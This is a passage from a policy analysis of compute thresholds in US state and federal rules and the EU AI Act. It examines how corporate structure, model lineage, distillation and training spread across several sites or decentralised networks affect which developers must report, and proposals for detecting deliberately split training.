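The laws are unclear about when such a change takes effect. They refer to the revenue that a developer and its affiliates had in the preceding year, but do not specify the date on which a company must be an affiliate. The natural reading combines today's affiliates with last year's revenue. On that reading, Cursor would become a large developer as soon as SpaceX took control. A developer with no revenue of its own could also lose its periodic duties on the day its parent sold it, because the parent's revenue would no longer count.

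### Regulating the developer instead of the model

If a company can easily redraw its internal units, it may make sense to regulate the company as a whole. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argued for applying rules to the largest developers as businesses in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. The trigger could be a company's yearly spending on AI research and development instead of the compute used for one model.

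One of their reasons is that training compute has become a weaker guide to what a model can do, partly because developers now improve results by using more computation when the model runs. Another is that many risks come from how a company behaves across all its work. A developer may guard its weights badly or rely on an unreleased model for its own research, and neither problem is confined to a single training run. A trigger based on the company also spares small firms and researchers that could not easily afford to comply.

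A developer's total yearly spending, like its total yearly compute, stays the same however it splits its runs. Spending is also a better measure than revenue for the start-up in the earlier example, which spends a lot but has no revenue.

One objection is that a small company might build a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future, so the trigger needs to be set carefully. At the chip price assumed earlier, $1 billion buys about 7 × 10²⁶ operations. A trigger of $1 billion a year could therefore leave out a start-up that trained a model with several times the state laws' compute threshold.

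A company-level spending trigger might also cover a large retailer or carmaker that spends heavily on AI without training anything close to a frontier model. The rule would need to define relevant spending, and accountants can relabel spending much as engineers can relabel runs. The trigger also depends on what counts as one company. If the trigger were $1 billion, with no rule for combining affiliates' spending, a developer that spends $4 billion a year could divide itself into four subsidiaries that each spend exactly $1 billion, and none would exceed the trigger.

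The state laws already combine the two approaches. They use a model's compute to decide who is a frontier developer and the group's revenue to decide which of those developers have the heavier duties. That seems reasonable, but a company must meet both tests before it has to report periodically. If the second test accepted either high revenue or high spending, the rule would cover the start-up and still exempt companies that train no frontier model.

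### Few developers, all of them well known

Ambiguities about joint ventures and minority stakes may matter little for the companies that train frontier models. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its thresholds, and the best-known developers have revenues many times $500 million. The parent in the example, with revenue of $20 billion, would have to split into at least 40 unaffiliated companies to bring each one down to $500 million, and its investors, staff and customers would notice. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the large developers that have filed statements, so a well-known developer's disappearance from a list would attract attention.

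Giving up control also has a serious drawback, because a parent without a controlling stake in a start-up cannot decide what the start-up trains or who may use the result. Few companies would give up that power over their most valuable product to avoid sending a confidential summary four times a year.

This argument is largely right for established developers, and a corporate reorganisation is unlikely to free any of them from reporting. It is weaker for new companies. Researchers can leave a large developer, raise money and train a frontier model before selling anything, and the revenue test excludes their company without any reorganisation. Some of these companies will be well known from the start, but officials still cannot require three-month summaries from them.

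The state agencies can easily work out that Google and OpenAI are large frontier developers, but they cannot tell from this how many models either company has trained, or whether two models with different names are versions of the same one.

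## When do successive or combined models count as one model?

A developer might pre-train a model in January, fine-tune it for release in April and add more reinforcement learning for a second release in July. In October the developer might use the July version to help train a smaller, cheaper model. An engineer could count four models, because the weights differ each time. A lawyer could count two or even one, because each stage builds on the one before.

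The October step uses distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). The student has its own weights but benefits from the computing that went into the teacher. Developers can also merge models, for instance by averaging the weights of two that share the same design. A rule that sets a threshold for "a model" therefore has to specify how much of the computing that went into earlier models counts towards the new model's total.

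### One model from pre-training onwards

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) answer this question in detail. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the EU AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

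In paragraph 23, the Commission accepts that distillation and merging make it hard to say where a model begins and ends, and decides to read "model" broadly. A model begins with its large pre-training run, and anything the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, later does to it is part of the same model, whether before or after release. The April and July releases would therefore be one model, and their compute would be added together.

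The four-stage split that might have worked under the BIS proposal fails under this rule, because all four stages belong to one model. The rule can also cover the two subsidiaries that trained a model together and each fell short of California's threshold. If the parent has them develop the model and then markets it under its own name, the parent is the provider and all the compute counts.

The broad definition has a drawback for anyone who wants a series of reports, because a provider has to notify the Commission only once per model. Suppose a provider reports compute of 1.1 × 10²⁵ and then keeps training the same model until the total reaches 4 × 10²⁵. The Commission does not ask for a second notice, and officials see the new figure only if they request the provider's technical documentation.

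The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

The Commission may revise the guidelines, and it has already changed the threshold at which a model counts as general-purpose. An earlier working paper suggested 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but the final figure is 10²³. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose models to both April and July 2026, which might suggest a new version, but it describes the same 10²³ criterion. The publication page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the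 date as 18 July 2025 and lists no later text, so the law firm may have the year wrong, and the 2025 version probably still stands.

### When another company continues the training

Section 3.2 of the guidelines has a separate rule for a company that modifies someone else's model and is not working for the original provider. That company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

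The test is relative because larger models take more compute to modify. Training a model with twice as many parameters on the same extra data takes about twice as many operations. A fixed limit would therefore apply to a modest change to a large model but not to a much deeper change to a small one.

Suppose a provider trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all of it spent on updating the weights. The provider then spends a further 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the model, so the actual total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

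| Who does the further training | What the Commission compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The original provider | 1.1 × 10²⁵ with the threshold of 10²⁵ | The provider must notify |
| A contractor working for the provider | 1.1 × 10²⁵ with the threshold of 10²⁵ | The provider must notify |
| An unrelated company that knows or can estimate the original compute | 2 × 10²⁴ with a limit of 3 × 10²⁴ | Nobody has to notify |
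| An unrelated company that can do neither | 2 × 10²⁴ with a limit of about 3.3 × 10²² | The company becomes a provider, but may not have to notify |

In the first two rows, the two-week deadline may start as soon as the provider budgets for the extra training, since it then knows that the model will cross the threshold. The provider can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, but its obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument.

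The unrelated company in the third row used 22 per cent of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, so it doesn't become a provider. The original provider's total stays at 9 × 10²⁴ because it had no part in the later work. If the original provider had produced the same weights itself, it would have had to notify the Commission. The Commission could still designate the model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but it would first have to learn that the model existed.

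The last row depends on a fallback in paragraph 64. If the company cannot be expected to know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of a legal threshold, which is 10²³ for an original model without systemic risk. The company has used 60 times this limit, so it becomes the provider of a general-purpose model.

It is less clear whether the company must also notify. Section 3.2 presumes systemic risk in a modified model only when the original already had that status. Elsewhere, the Commission tells providers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights they build on, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵. But the fallback applies only to a company that cannot estimate that figure, so it could hardly be expected to report it.

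These results can also change with the counting method. For a model without systemic risk, the one-third test uses only the compute that directly updated the weights. If 3.5 × 10²⁴ of the original 9 × 10²⁴ had gone into generating training data, the remaining 5.5 × 10²⁴ would give a limit of about 1.8 × 10²⁴, and the company in the third row would become a provider. Providers may also use any estimate they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider whose true total was 1.1 × 10²⁵ could in good faith report 8.5 × 10²⁴, and so not notify.

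Several modifications in a row create a larger gap. If four unrelated companies train the model in turn, each adding no more than a third of the original 9 × 10²⁴, the total could reach 2.1 × 10²⁵ without any of them becoming a provider. If each company instead measures its work against the model it received, the total can grow by a third each time and reach about 2.8 × 10²⁵. Section 3.2 does not specify which model is the "original" in such a chain, and it has no rule for adding up several small modifications by the same company.

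The European Commission says in its guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the one-third test, which it describes as mainly forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* calls the test a high threshold that excludes most fine-tuning. A company whose modification meets the test has to document only its own changes and new training data, although it has further duties if the model poses systemic risk.

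Determining who modified a model may be harder than doing the arithmetic. Many customers fine-tune a model through an online service and never receive its weights. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be important in deciding whether the customer or the provider made the modification. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a more recent Commission FAQ that also refers to operational control over the resulting system.

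### Merged and distilled models

Under paragraph 121, a provider that merges models is to include the compute used to produce the weights it combines. The same applies if it uses existing weights as the starting point for a new model. A provider therefore can't reset the compute count by announcing a new pre-training run, unless it also discards the old weights.

The paragraph leaves open whether pre-training shared by combined models counts once or more than once. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, fine-tunes two copies with 1 × 10²⁴ each and then averages their weights. The chips have performed 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Adding the full history of each copy counts the pre-training twice and gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Counting each operation once seems the better reading, since the Act refers to the computation used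 for a model's training.

The rules for distillation are much more lenient. Under paragraph 122, a provider need not count the compute used to train the teacher. The provider must still count the compute the teacher uses to generate private training data, even if that data is later discarded. The paragraph also excludes compute used for testing and failed experiments.

Suppose a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Generating data with it takes another 1 × 10²⁴, and training a student model on those data takes 3 × 10²⁴. The student's official total is 4 × 10²⁴, which is well below the threshold and leaves out more than 90 per cent of the 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations used for the two models together.

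The Commission might argue that a student model is a later version of its teacher if one company trains both. Paragraph 23 mentions distillation and treats all development "downstream of this large pre-training run" as part of the same model. But a student with new weights is not obviously a continuation of its teacher, and paragraph 122 makes more sense if the two are separate models. The argument would be even weaker against a company that distilled an unrelated company's model.

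Models can also work together without being merged. A product could divide each task among five models, each trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the provider would not have to report their total compute because their weights are never combined. The Commission has proposed a stricter approach for high-risk AI systems, which the Act regulates separately. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines treat linked systems with a combined purpose as one system and assess split designs as a whole to prevent circumvention. The guidelines on general-purpose models have no such rule for compute.

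### California's two approaches

SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run together with those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If the example is scaled up tenfold to match California's higher threshold, a developer that uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify its own model, originally trained with 9 × 10²⁵, has trained a frontier model.

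If an unrelated company adds the same amount, the finished model may still exceed 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much compute on it. On a literal reading, it is again a frontier model without a frontier developer. The New York and Illinois wording about people "acting in concert" would probably not apply if the second company had merely downloaded the first company's weights.

California is more lenient than the EU towards an outside company that does a lot of further training. A company that added 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or 56 per cent of the original compute, would become the provider under the Commission's one-third test. It would not become a frontier developer under California's SB 53, because it would have used only half of the 10²⁶ operations the law requires. SB 53 also has no express rule for merged or distilled models.

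An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would instead have counted some fine-tuned versions of a model as new models. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), the bill defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

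Below that level, the result would have been a "covered model derivative", a category that also included exact copies, copies modified in other ways after training, and copies combined with other software. SB 1047 therefore had a legal term linking a model to the versions derived from it, which SB 53 lacks.

However, SB 1047's rules on descendant models applied only if the original model was already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning would apparently not have counted if the starting model was below 10²⁶ operations. The developer that added 2 × 10²⁵ to its own model of 9 × 10²⁵ could therefore have avoided coverage under SB 1047, but SB 53 covers it.

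SB 1047 would also have set a fixed limit for fine-tuning of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whereas the Commission's limit is 33 per cent of the original model's compute. The two are close for a model of 10²⁶ operations, where the bill's limit equals 30 per cent. For a model of 10²⁷ operations, the bill would have required only 3 per cent more compute to create a new covered model.

### Techniques that need less compute

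Before the Commission published its guidelines, Pistillo and Villalobos were concerned that developers could use certain training methods to stay below a threshold and still build a model as capable as one above it. Their paper covers fine-tuning, reusing existing models, and model expansion, as well as using more compute when a model runs.

They wanted to separate ordinary fine-tuning from what they call disguised retraining. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Counting every version seemed impractical to them, so they looked for the smallest amount of training that would produce a detectable improvement.

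They based their estimate on the 2022 *Chinchilla* paper, which measured how a language model's loss (its prediction error) falls as training compute grows. The loss varied by about 1 per cent by chance, so they required an improvement of 2 per cent to be reasonably sure that it was real. In their version of the formula, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The compute must therefore grow by a factor of:

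0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is a 14.4 per cent increase, which they round up to 15. They would count fine-tuning towards the threshold whenever it uses more than 15 per cent of the original compute, whether all at once or in stages.

This figure gives a regulator a clear threshold, but it measures a detectable change in average prediction error, which may be a poor measure of danger. A developer could use far less compute to teach a model one harmful skill. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute.

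Pistillo and Villalobos use "model reuse" to mean distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning, kickstarting and reincarnation. In kickstarting, a trained model gives demonstrations to a new one, which can eventually surpass it. Reincarnation covers other ways of using earlier models to speed up the training of a new one. In one experiment, a kickstarted model matched the performance of a model trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. Studies of reincarnation found savings of 10 to 15 times for matching the earlier model and 2 to 5 times for surpassing it. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at up to about ten times for all three methods.

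A tenfold saving in compute looks like an upper limit for distillation. Some of the examples show that the student was smaller than the teacher, but not that it was equally capable. In the direct comparison plotted, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute than ordinary ones for the same performance, which is a 2.5-fold saving. Most of the evidence also comes from models far smaller than those near the thresholds.

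In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos report savings of 20 to 76 per cent, depending on the method.

The Commission's guidelines address some of these concerns and leave others alone.

| Technique | What Pistillo and Villalobos proposed | What the Commission decided in July 2025 |
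|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it above 15% of the original compute | The provider counts all of it; another company becomes a provider above one-third |
| Distillation and other reuse | Cover the student whenever the teacher is above the threshold, or make the threshold ten times lower | Leave out the compute used to train a teacher |
| Model expansion | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth of its usual level | Add the compute behind the earlier weights, with no allowance for savings |

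The Commission is stricter than Pistillo and Villalobos about fine-tuning by the model's own provider and more lenient about fine-tuning by anyone else. Under the Commission's approach, a developer that trains a small model and then expands it into a larger one cannot count only the compute used in the second stage. But the approach does not address cases where expansion halves the compute needed and so keeps the combined total below the threshold. On distillation, the Commission did the opposite of what Pistillo and Villalobos recommended.

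Pistillo and Villalobos also warn that a developer could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it and sell only the student. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service. It could argue that teaching the student is such a process, so the developer would have to notify it about the teacher. But the Commission would first need to know that the teacher exists, which it could not tell from the student's own compute figure.

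### Does staying below the threshold make a model weaker?

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent because, for a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a less capable model. Less capable models generally pose less risk, so a developer that stays below the threshold has partly done what the regulator wanted. Heim and Koessler recognise that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability over time, but regard this as normal progress that regulators can handle by updating the threshold.

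Their argument works well against a developer that simply stops training early, but not against one that divides the same training into stages, because the finished model has received all the compute and loses nothing. It also fails for distillation when the rule leaves out the teacher's compute. The student in the earlier example is capable partly because of the 5 × 10²⁵ operations spent on its teacher, but none of them count toward the student's total.

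Heim and Koessler's claim is therefore more convincing about all the compute behind a model than about the compute a rule assigns to it. Model expansion better fits their idea of normal progress, because the developer performs fewer operations for the same result. A regulator can respond to model expansion by lowering the threshold, but to deal with staging and distillation it has to change which compute it adds together.

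They also recommend counting less compute than the Commission does, by measuring only pre-training. This is partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14 per cent, apart from one small robotics model. Re-measuring a model after every round of fine-tuning would burden developers for little gain. In the worked example, they would ignore the further 2 × 10²⁴ if it was fine-tuning, and the model would stay below the threshold even if its own provider did that work.

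They have good reason not to worry about an error of that size. The compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so the 22 per cent difference between 9 × 10²⁴ and 1.1 × 10²⁵ amounted to less than two months of growth. A developer that kept one model just under the threshold would probably exceed it with the next.

The case for ignoring later training has weakened since 2024, however, because developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning. A rule that counts only pre-training also gives them a reason to label more of their training as something else. Heim and Koessler themselves note that changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They would account for those improvements by testing the finished model's capabilities, which is sensible, but a capability test does not measure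 how much training the developer did.

### What a model's name reveals

Officials who receive no compute figures may have to rely on model names, which are weak evidence of how many models exist. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards, but someone counting names would find two. If a developer reported the full training compute under each of two such names, the total would be twice the real amount.

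Whether such a pair is one model for every purpose depends on whether the safeguards are separate filters or trained into the weights. Heim and Koessler use "model" for the weights and source code and "system" for everything built around them. If the safeguards are separate filters, the two products are different systems that share a model. If the developer trained the safeguards into one version, the weights differ, but the Commission would still treat both versions as the same model under paragraph 23.

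The distinction matters for evaluations too. A test of what the bare model knows about biological weapons would apply to both products, but a test of whether users can extract that knowledge would not, because the safeguards affect the result. A report that gave only one result for "the model" could mislead an official about either product.

Version numbers are not a reliable way to decide whether successive models count as one. Developers choose them mainly for their customers, and a step from 5 to 5.1 could mean a little fine-tuning or a new pre-training run. A developer can also replace the weights behind an online service and keep the old name.

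An auditor could check whether two products use identical weights by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from the weight files. But even a tiny amount of further training changes the hash, so a mismatch would not show whether the second model was derived from the first or unrelated to it. To establish that, the auditor would need the developer's own record of the model's lineage.

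## What happens when training is spread over several sites or cloud providers?

A record of a model's lineage would list the stages of its training, but even one stage can run on chips in several buildings that belong to different companies. A rule that counts hardware must specify which of those chips count as one cluster. US officials wrote two definitions of a cluster less than a year apart, and the two can give different results for the same machines.

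### Two definitions of a cluster

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) defined a reportable cluster as a set of machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and a theoretical top speed of 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. BIS's 2024 proposal kept the top speed, raised the network speed to over 300 Gbit/s and dropped the single-site condition. According to Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, California's vetoed SB 1047 used both of the order's speed thresholds, also without the single-site condition. None of these definitions is in force, but a legislator who wanted cluster reports would probably start from them.

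Network speed matters because chips that train one model together usually have to exchange data constantly. Both federal texts require the machines to be "transitively connected", so a chain of fast links is enough. If machine A has a fast link to machine B, and B has one to C, A and C belong to the same cluster even without a direct link.

The theoretical top speed is the number of chips multiplied by the maximum speed of each. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so 100,000 of them reach 10²⁰. On 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but also usable for training, the chip is twice as fast, so 50,000 reach the same total. Neither the order nor the BIS text specifies the number format. Chip makers also advertise a further doubling of speed for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros. BIS excluded that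 higher figure but the order did not, so a company with 30,000 H100s could have been above the order's threshold and below BIS's.

Suppose a company has 240,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10¹⁵, which makes 2.4 × 10²⁰ in all.

| Where the chips are | Links within each site | Links between sites | Clusters under the order | Clusters under the BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One data centre | 400 Gbit/s | None | One of 2.4 × 10²⁰ | One of 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
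| One data centre | 200 Gbit/s | None | One of 2.4 × 10²⁰ | None |
| Two data centres with 120,000 chips each | 400 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s | Two of 1.2 × 10²⁰ | One of 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Three data centres with 80,000 chips each | 400 Gbit/s | 400 Gbit/s | None | One of 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| Three data centres with 80,000 chips each | 400 Gbit/s | 100 Gbit/s | None | None |

Under the order, the company no longer has to report any of its chips if it moves them from one data centre to three, because no single site then reaches 10²⁰ operations per second. The BIS definition still covers them, but only if the links between the sites exceed 300 Gbit/s.

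It is unclear whether a link between cities would have counted. BIS referred only to "networking" in the preamble to its proposal, but used "data center networking" in the regulatory text in the Federal Register. A company could have argued that a long-distance cable is not data center networking. BIS could have replied that, on that reading, dropping the single-site condition would have achieved very little.

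If long-distance links do count, the definition may cover too much. A large cloud company may have fast links between nearly all its data centres, and a chain of those links could make them all count as one cluster. BIS would then have received a single total for all of them, and could have learned little from it about how much hardware any one training run could use.

Some smaller points in the texts are also unclear. Neither definition specifies whether the speed is for one cable or for all of them together, so four cables of 100 Gbit/s could count as 100 or 400 Gbit/s. The order's "single datacenter" could mean one building or a campus of several.

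### Why developers already train across sites

Developers spread training over several sites mainly because it is hard to find enough electricity in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* puts the power demand of the largest training runs at well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that spreading the demand over several counties or states eases the problem. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although neither company has published the distances between the sites.

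Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* how a developer could run 10 gigawatts of training across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. It expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first.

Hardware for a run of that size would still have been reportable under both definitions if the run had been divided among the dozen sites. Each site would draw about 830 megawatts, enough for almost 600,000 H100s if each chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking. That is about six times the threshold. The order would have counted 12 clusters and the BIS proposal perhaps one, so the number of clusters would be a poor guide to the company's capacity, but the total capacity reported would be about the same.

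The location of the chips should not affect a training run's compute total. BIS applied its threshold to a training run wherever it took place, and the state laws set no condition on where training happens. A developer that trains one model in three cities has to add up the operations from all three.

Another part of the executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers that trained large models. Until the department set its own test, a model qualified only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer trained it in a single data centre, on a cluster that met the order's definition. A foreign customer that used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, three times the threshold, across three sites of 80,000 chips each would not have met this test.

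### Who possesses a rented cluster?

Many developers rent at least some of their chips. Suppose an investment company owns a cluster of 120,000 chips, a cloud company operates it, and an AI developer rents all of it for two years. The cluster's top speed is 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second, so it is large enough to report under either federal definition.

The order applied to anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" such a cluster. The investment company acquired the cluster, while the cloud company has physical possession of it and may have developed it. The developer decides what the chips do but may never have visited the site. BIS did not define possession in its proposal. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney considered a similar case, in which an American company lets a foreign one use a cluster, and concluded only that the cluster "may or may not be in the possession of the U.S. company".

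If all three companies reported the cluster, BIS would have recorded 3.6 × 10²⁰ instead of 1.2 × 10²⁰, unless it noticed that all three reports gave the same location. The cluster was less likely to go unreported, because the investment company plainly acquired the chips. But if that company were foreign, the duty to report could have depended on whether the cloud company or the developer had come "into possession" of the cluster. The proposal did not mention subsidiaries, as Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* points out, so the same question would have arisen if an American parent held the chips through a foreign subsidiary.

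Everyday descriptions are also unclear about who has a cluster. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) refers to a data centre at New Carlisle, with capacity equal to about 300,000 H100s, as Anthropic's. Amazon built and operates it, and Anthropic uses it to train and run its models. It could reasonably be described as either company's, so a reporting rule would have to specify which one files.

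A chip owner can report how many chips it has and where they are, but may not know what a customer trains on them. The customer developing the model knows about the training but may not know exactly which machines did it. BIS would have sent its questions about training and red-teaming to whichever company filed the notice, so an owner that trained no models could have answered truthfully that it had nothing to describe.

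When a developer rents from several providers, officials can learn even less about its work from hardware reports. If it rents 40,000 chips from each of three cloud companies, none of its leases reaches 10²⁰. All three providers may report large clusters, but an official could not tell from those reports that one customer had 120,000 chips. Conversely, a provider may rent a reportable cluster to a thousand small customers, none of which trains anything large.

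Two companies can also create a reporting gap by splitting the purchase of a cluster. Each might buy 60,000 chips, install them in the same hall and connect them to the other's. Together the machines would meet both definitions, but each company could argue that it had acquired only half a cluster. If the companies instead set up a joint venture to buy the chips, the venture would be the obvious entity to file the report, whoever controls it.

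The two texts also differ in timing. A company "possesses" a cluster for as long as it has one, so the order's wording covered existing clusters. BIS changed this in the regulatory text to "coming into possession", which happens once. A company that kept a cluster unchanged could therefore have sent seven quarterly confirmations of no new activity and then stopped, even though the cluster was still running. BIS may not have intended this, since elsewhere in the notice it described the duty as applying to companies that possess clusters.

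### Training with less communication

Both definitions use network speed to identify machines that can train a model together. That made sense when all large training runs needed very fast links. In a common method, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it on different data. The groups then combine their changes and start the next step from the same weights. They may do this several times a second, so a slow link leaves expensive chips idle.

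Newer methods let each group train alone for many steps before it combines its changes with the others. The best known is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. They found that groups could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, according to Epoch AI. Other methods compress the changes before sending them. In INTELLECT-1, a training run over the internet, participants trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

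A home internet connection typically uploads about 60 Mbit/s, which is 1/5,000 of BIS's 300 Gbit/s threshold. If developers can train a model over links that slow, a definition based on fast links will miss some of the machines that work together. The last arrangement in the table, with three sites and links of only 100 Gbit/s, would then be a practical way to train one model, and neither federal definition would cover it.

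Spreading the work makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute, so the developer needs about 1.5 times as much for the same result. It extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much as one. The extra operations count towards a threshold on training compute. A model that needed 5 × 10²⁵ operations in one data centre would need 7.5 × 10²⁵ across eight groups and 3 × 10²⁶ across 10,000, and the last figure is well above the states' threshold. A developer that spread its training this widely would therefore be more likely to owe a report, provided that someone added up the operations.

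### How large are decentralised runs?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes two situations that depend on these methods. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several large sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent participants contribute their own chips, often over the ordinary internet. Distributed training has already produced frontier models, but decentralised runs are still far smaller.

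In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues published *Covenant-72B*, which describes what they called the largest decentralised pre-training run to date. Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join. *Agora*, published in July 2026, describes a smaller run, Pluralis-8B, in which 330 contributors trained a model for 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six, gives a rough estimate of the compute for each of the main runs.

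| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate training compute | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 1,700 times |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 350 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 210 times |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 3,900 times |

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B's compute is within the range Epoch gave, so the gap was probably no smaller in 2026, unless a larger run followed in the second half of the year. On standard tests, Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B.

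The computing power used in decentralised runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because the organisers would have to attract an enormous number of chips. For comparison, it looked at Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers for protein research, and the Bitcoin network. At its peak, Folding@home could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum would pay for an AI site capable of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

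Decentralised training runs could reach fixed reporting thresholds even while they remain far behind the frontier. A run the size of Covenant-72B would have to grow 21-fold to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and 210-fold to reach the states' threshold of 10²⁶. At a growth rate of twentyfold a year, the first would take about one year and the second about 21 months. The smaller run in July suggests that growth may not be so steady, but legislators cannot assume that decentralised runs will stay outside their rules.

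Spreading training over several sites or providers would make it unclear who should report. In the Pluralis-8B run, each participant held only one part of the model, and nobody had all the weights. In California, the organiser of a run like this could say that it initiated the training but that the contributors used the compute. New York could perhaps treat 330 contributors as a group "acting in concert", although legislators probably did not have people with gaming computers in mind. An organiser that did count as a frontier developer would have to submit three-month summaries only if it also met the revenue test.

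### Compute structuring

These methods also make it easier to split a job deliberately to stay below a threshold, a practice called compute structuring. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) found in a simulation that a developer could train large models on small, unregistered clusters, though at far greater cost near the frontier. Rahman recommended countermeasures such as chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

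Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are more optimistic about rented chips. They compare structuring to splitting a bank transaction to avoid a report. In their method, a cloud provider identifies all of a customer's jobs that could be training, using information it mostly collects already, such as how many chips the customer reserved and for how long. It then adds up the compute used by those jobs and asks for an inspection if the total is too high.

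The method assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host frontier training, that these companies know who their customers are, and that they share records of large jobs with each other or with a regulator. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such sharing exists only in part. They also assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, since a slower developer would fall behind the field.

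The paper identifies one case in which its method would fail, where the parts of a run could train almost independently and exchange hardly any data. Nobody had shown that this worked at frontier scale when the paper was written. The method is designed to risk false alarms rather than miss a run, so some customers would face inspections for ordinary work.

Seferis and Fist support their conclusion by reasoning through possible cases. They did not test the method on real frontier training, and they note that the public data on cloud workloads do not represent such training. The method adds up jobs by customer, so a provider would need to know when two accounts belonged to the same corporate group. The method would not apply to a company that trained in its own data centres, because that company would not be a cloud provider's customer.

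*Distributed and Decentralised Training* is more pessimistic about detection but identifies the same obstacle. It predicts that detection will be difficult unless providers share information, and argues that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is too slow. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether governments and cloud companies will set up this sharing, which is more a political question than a technical one.

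### Do compute thresholds still work?

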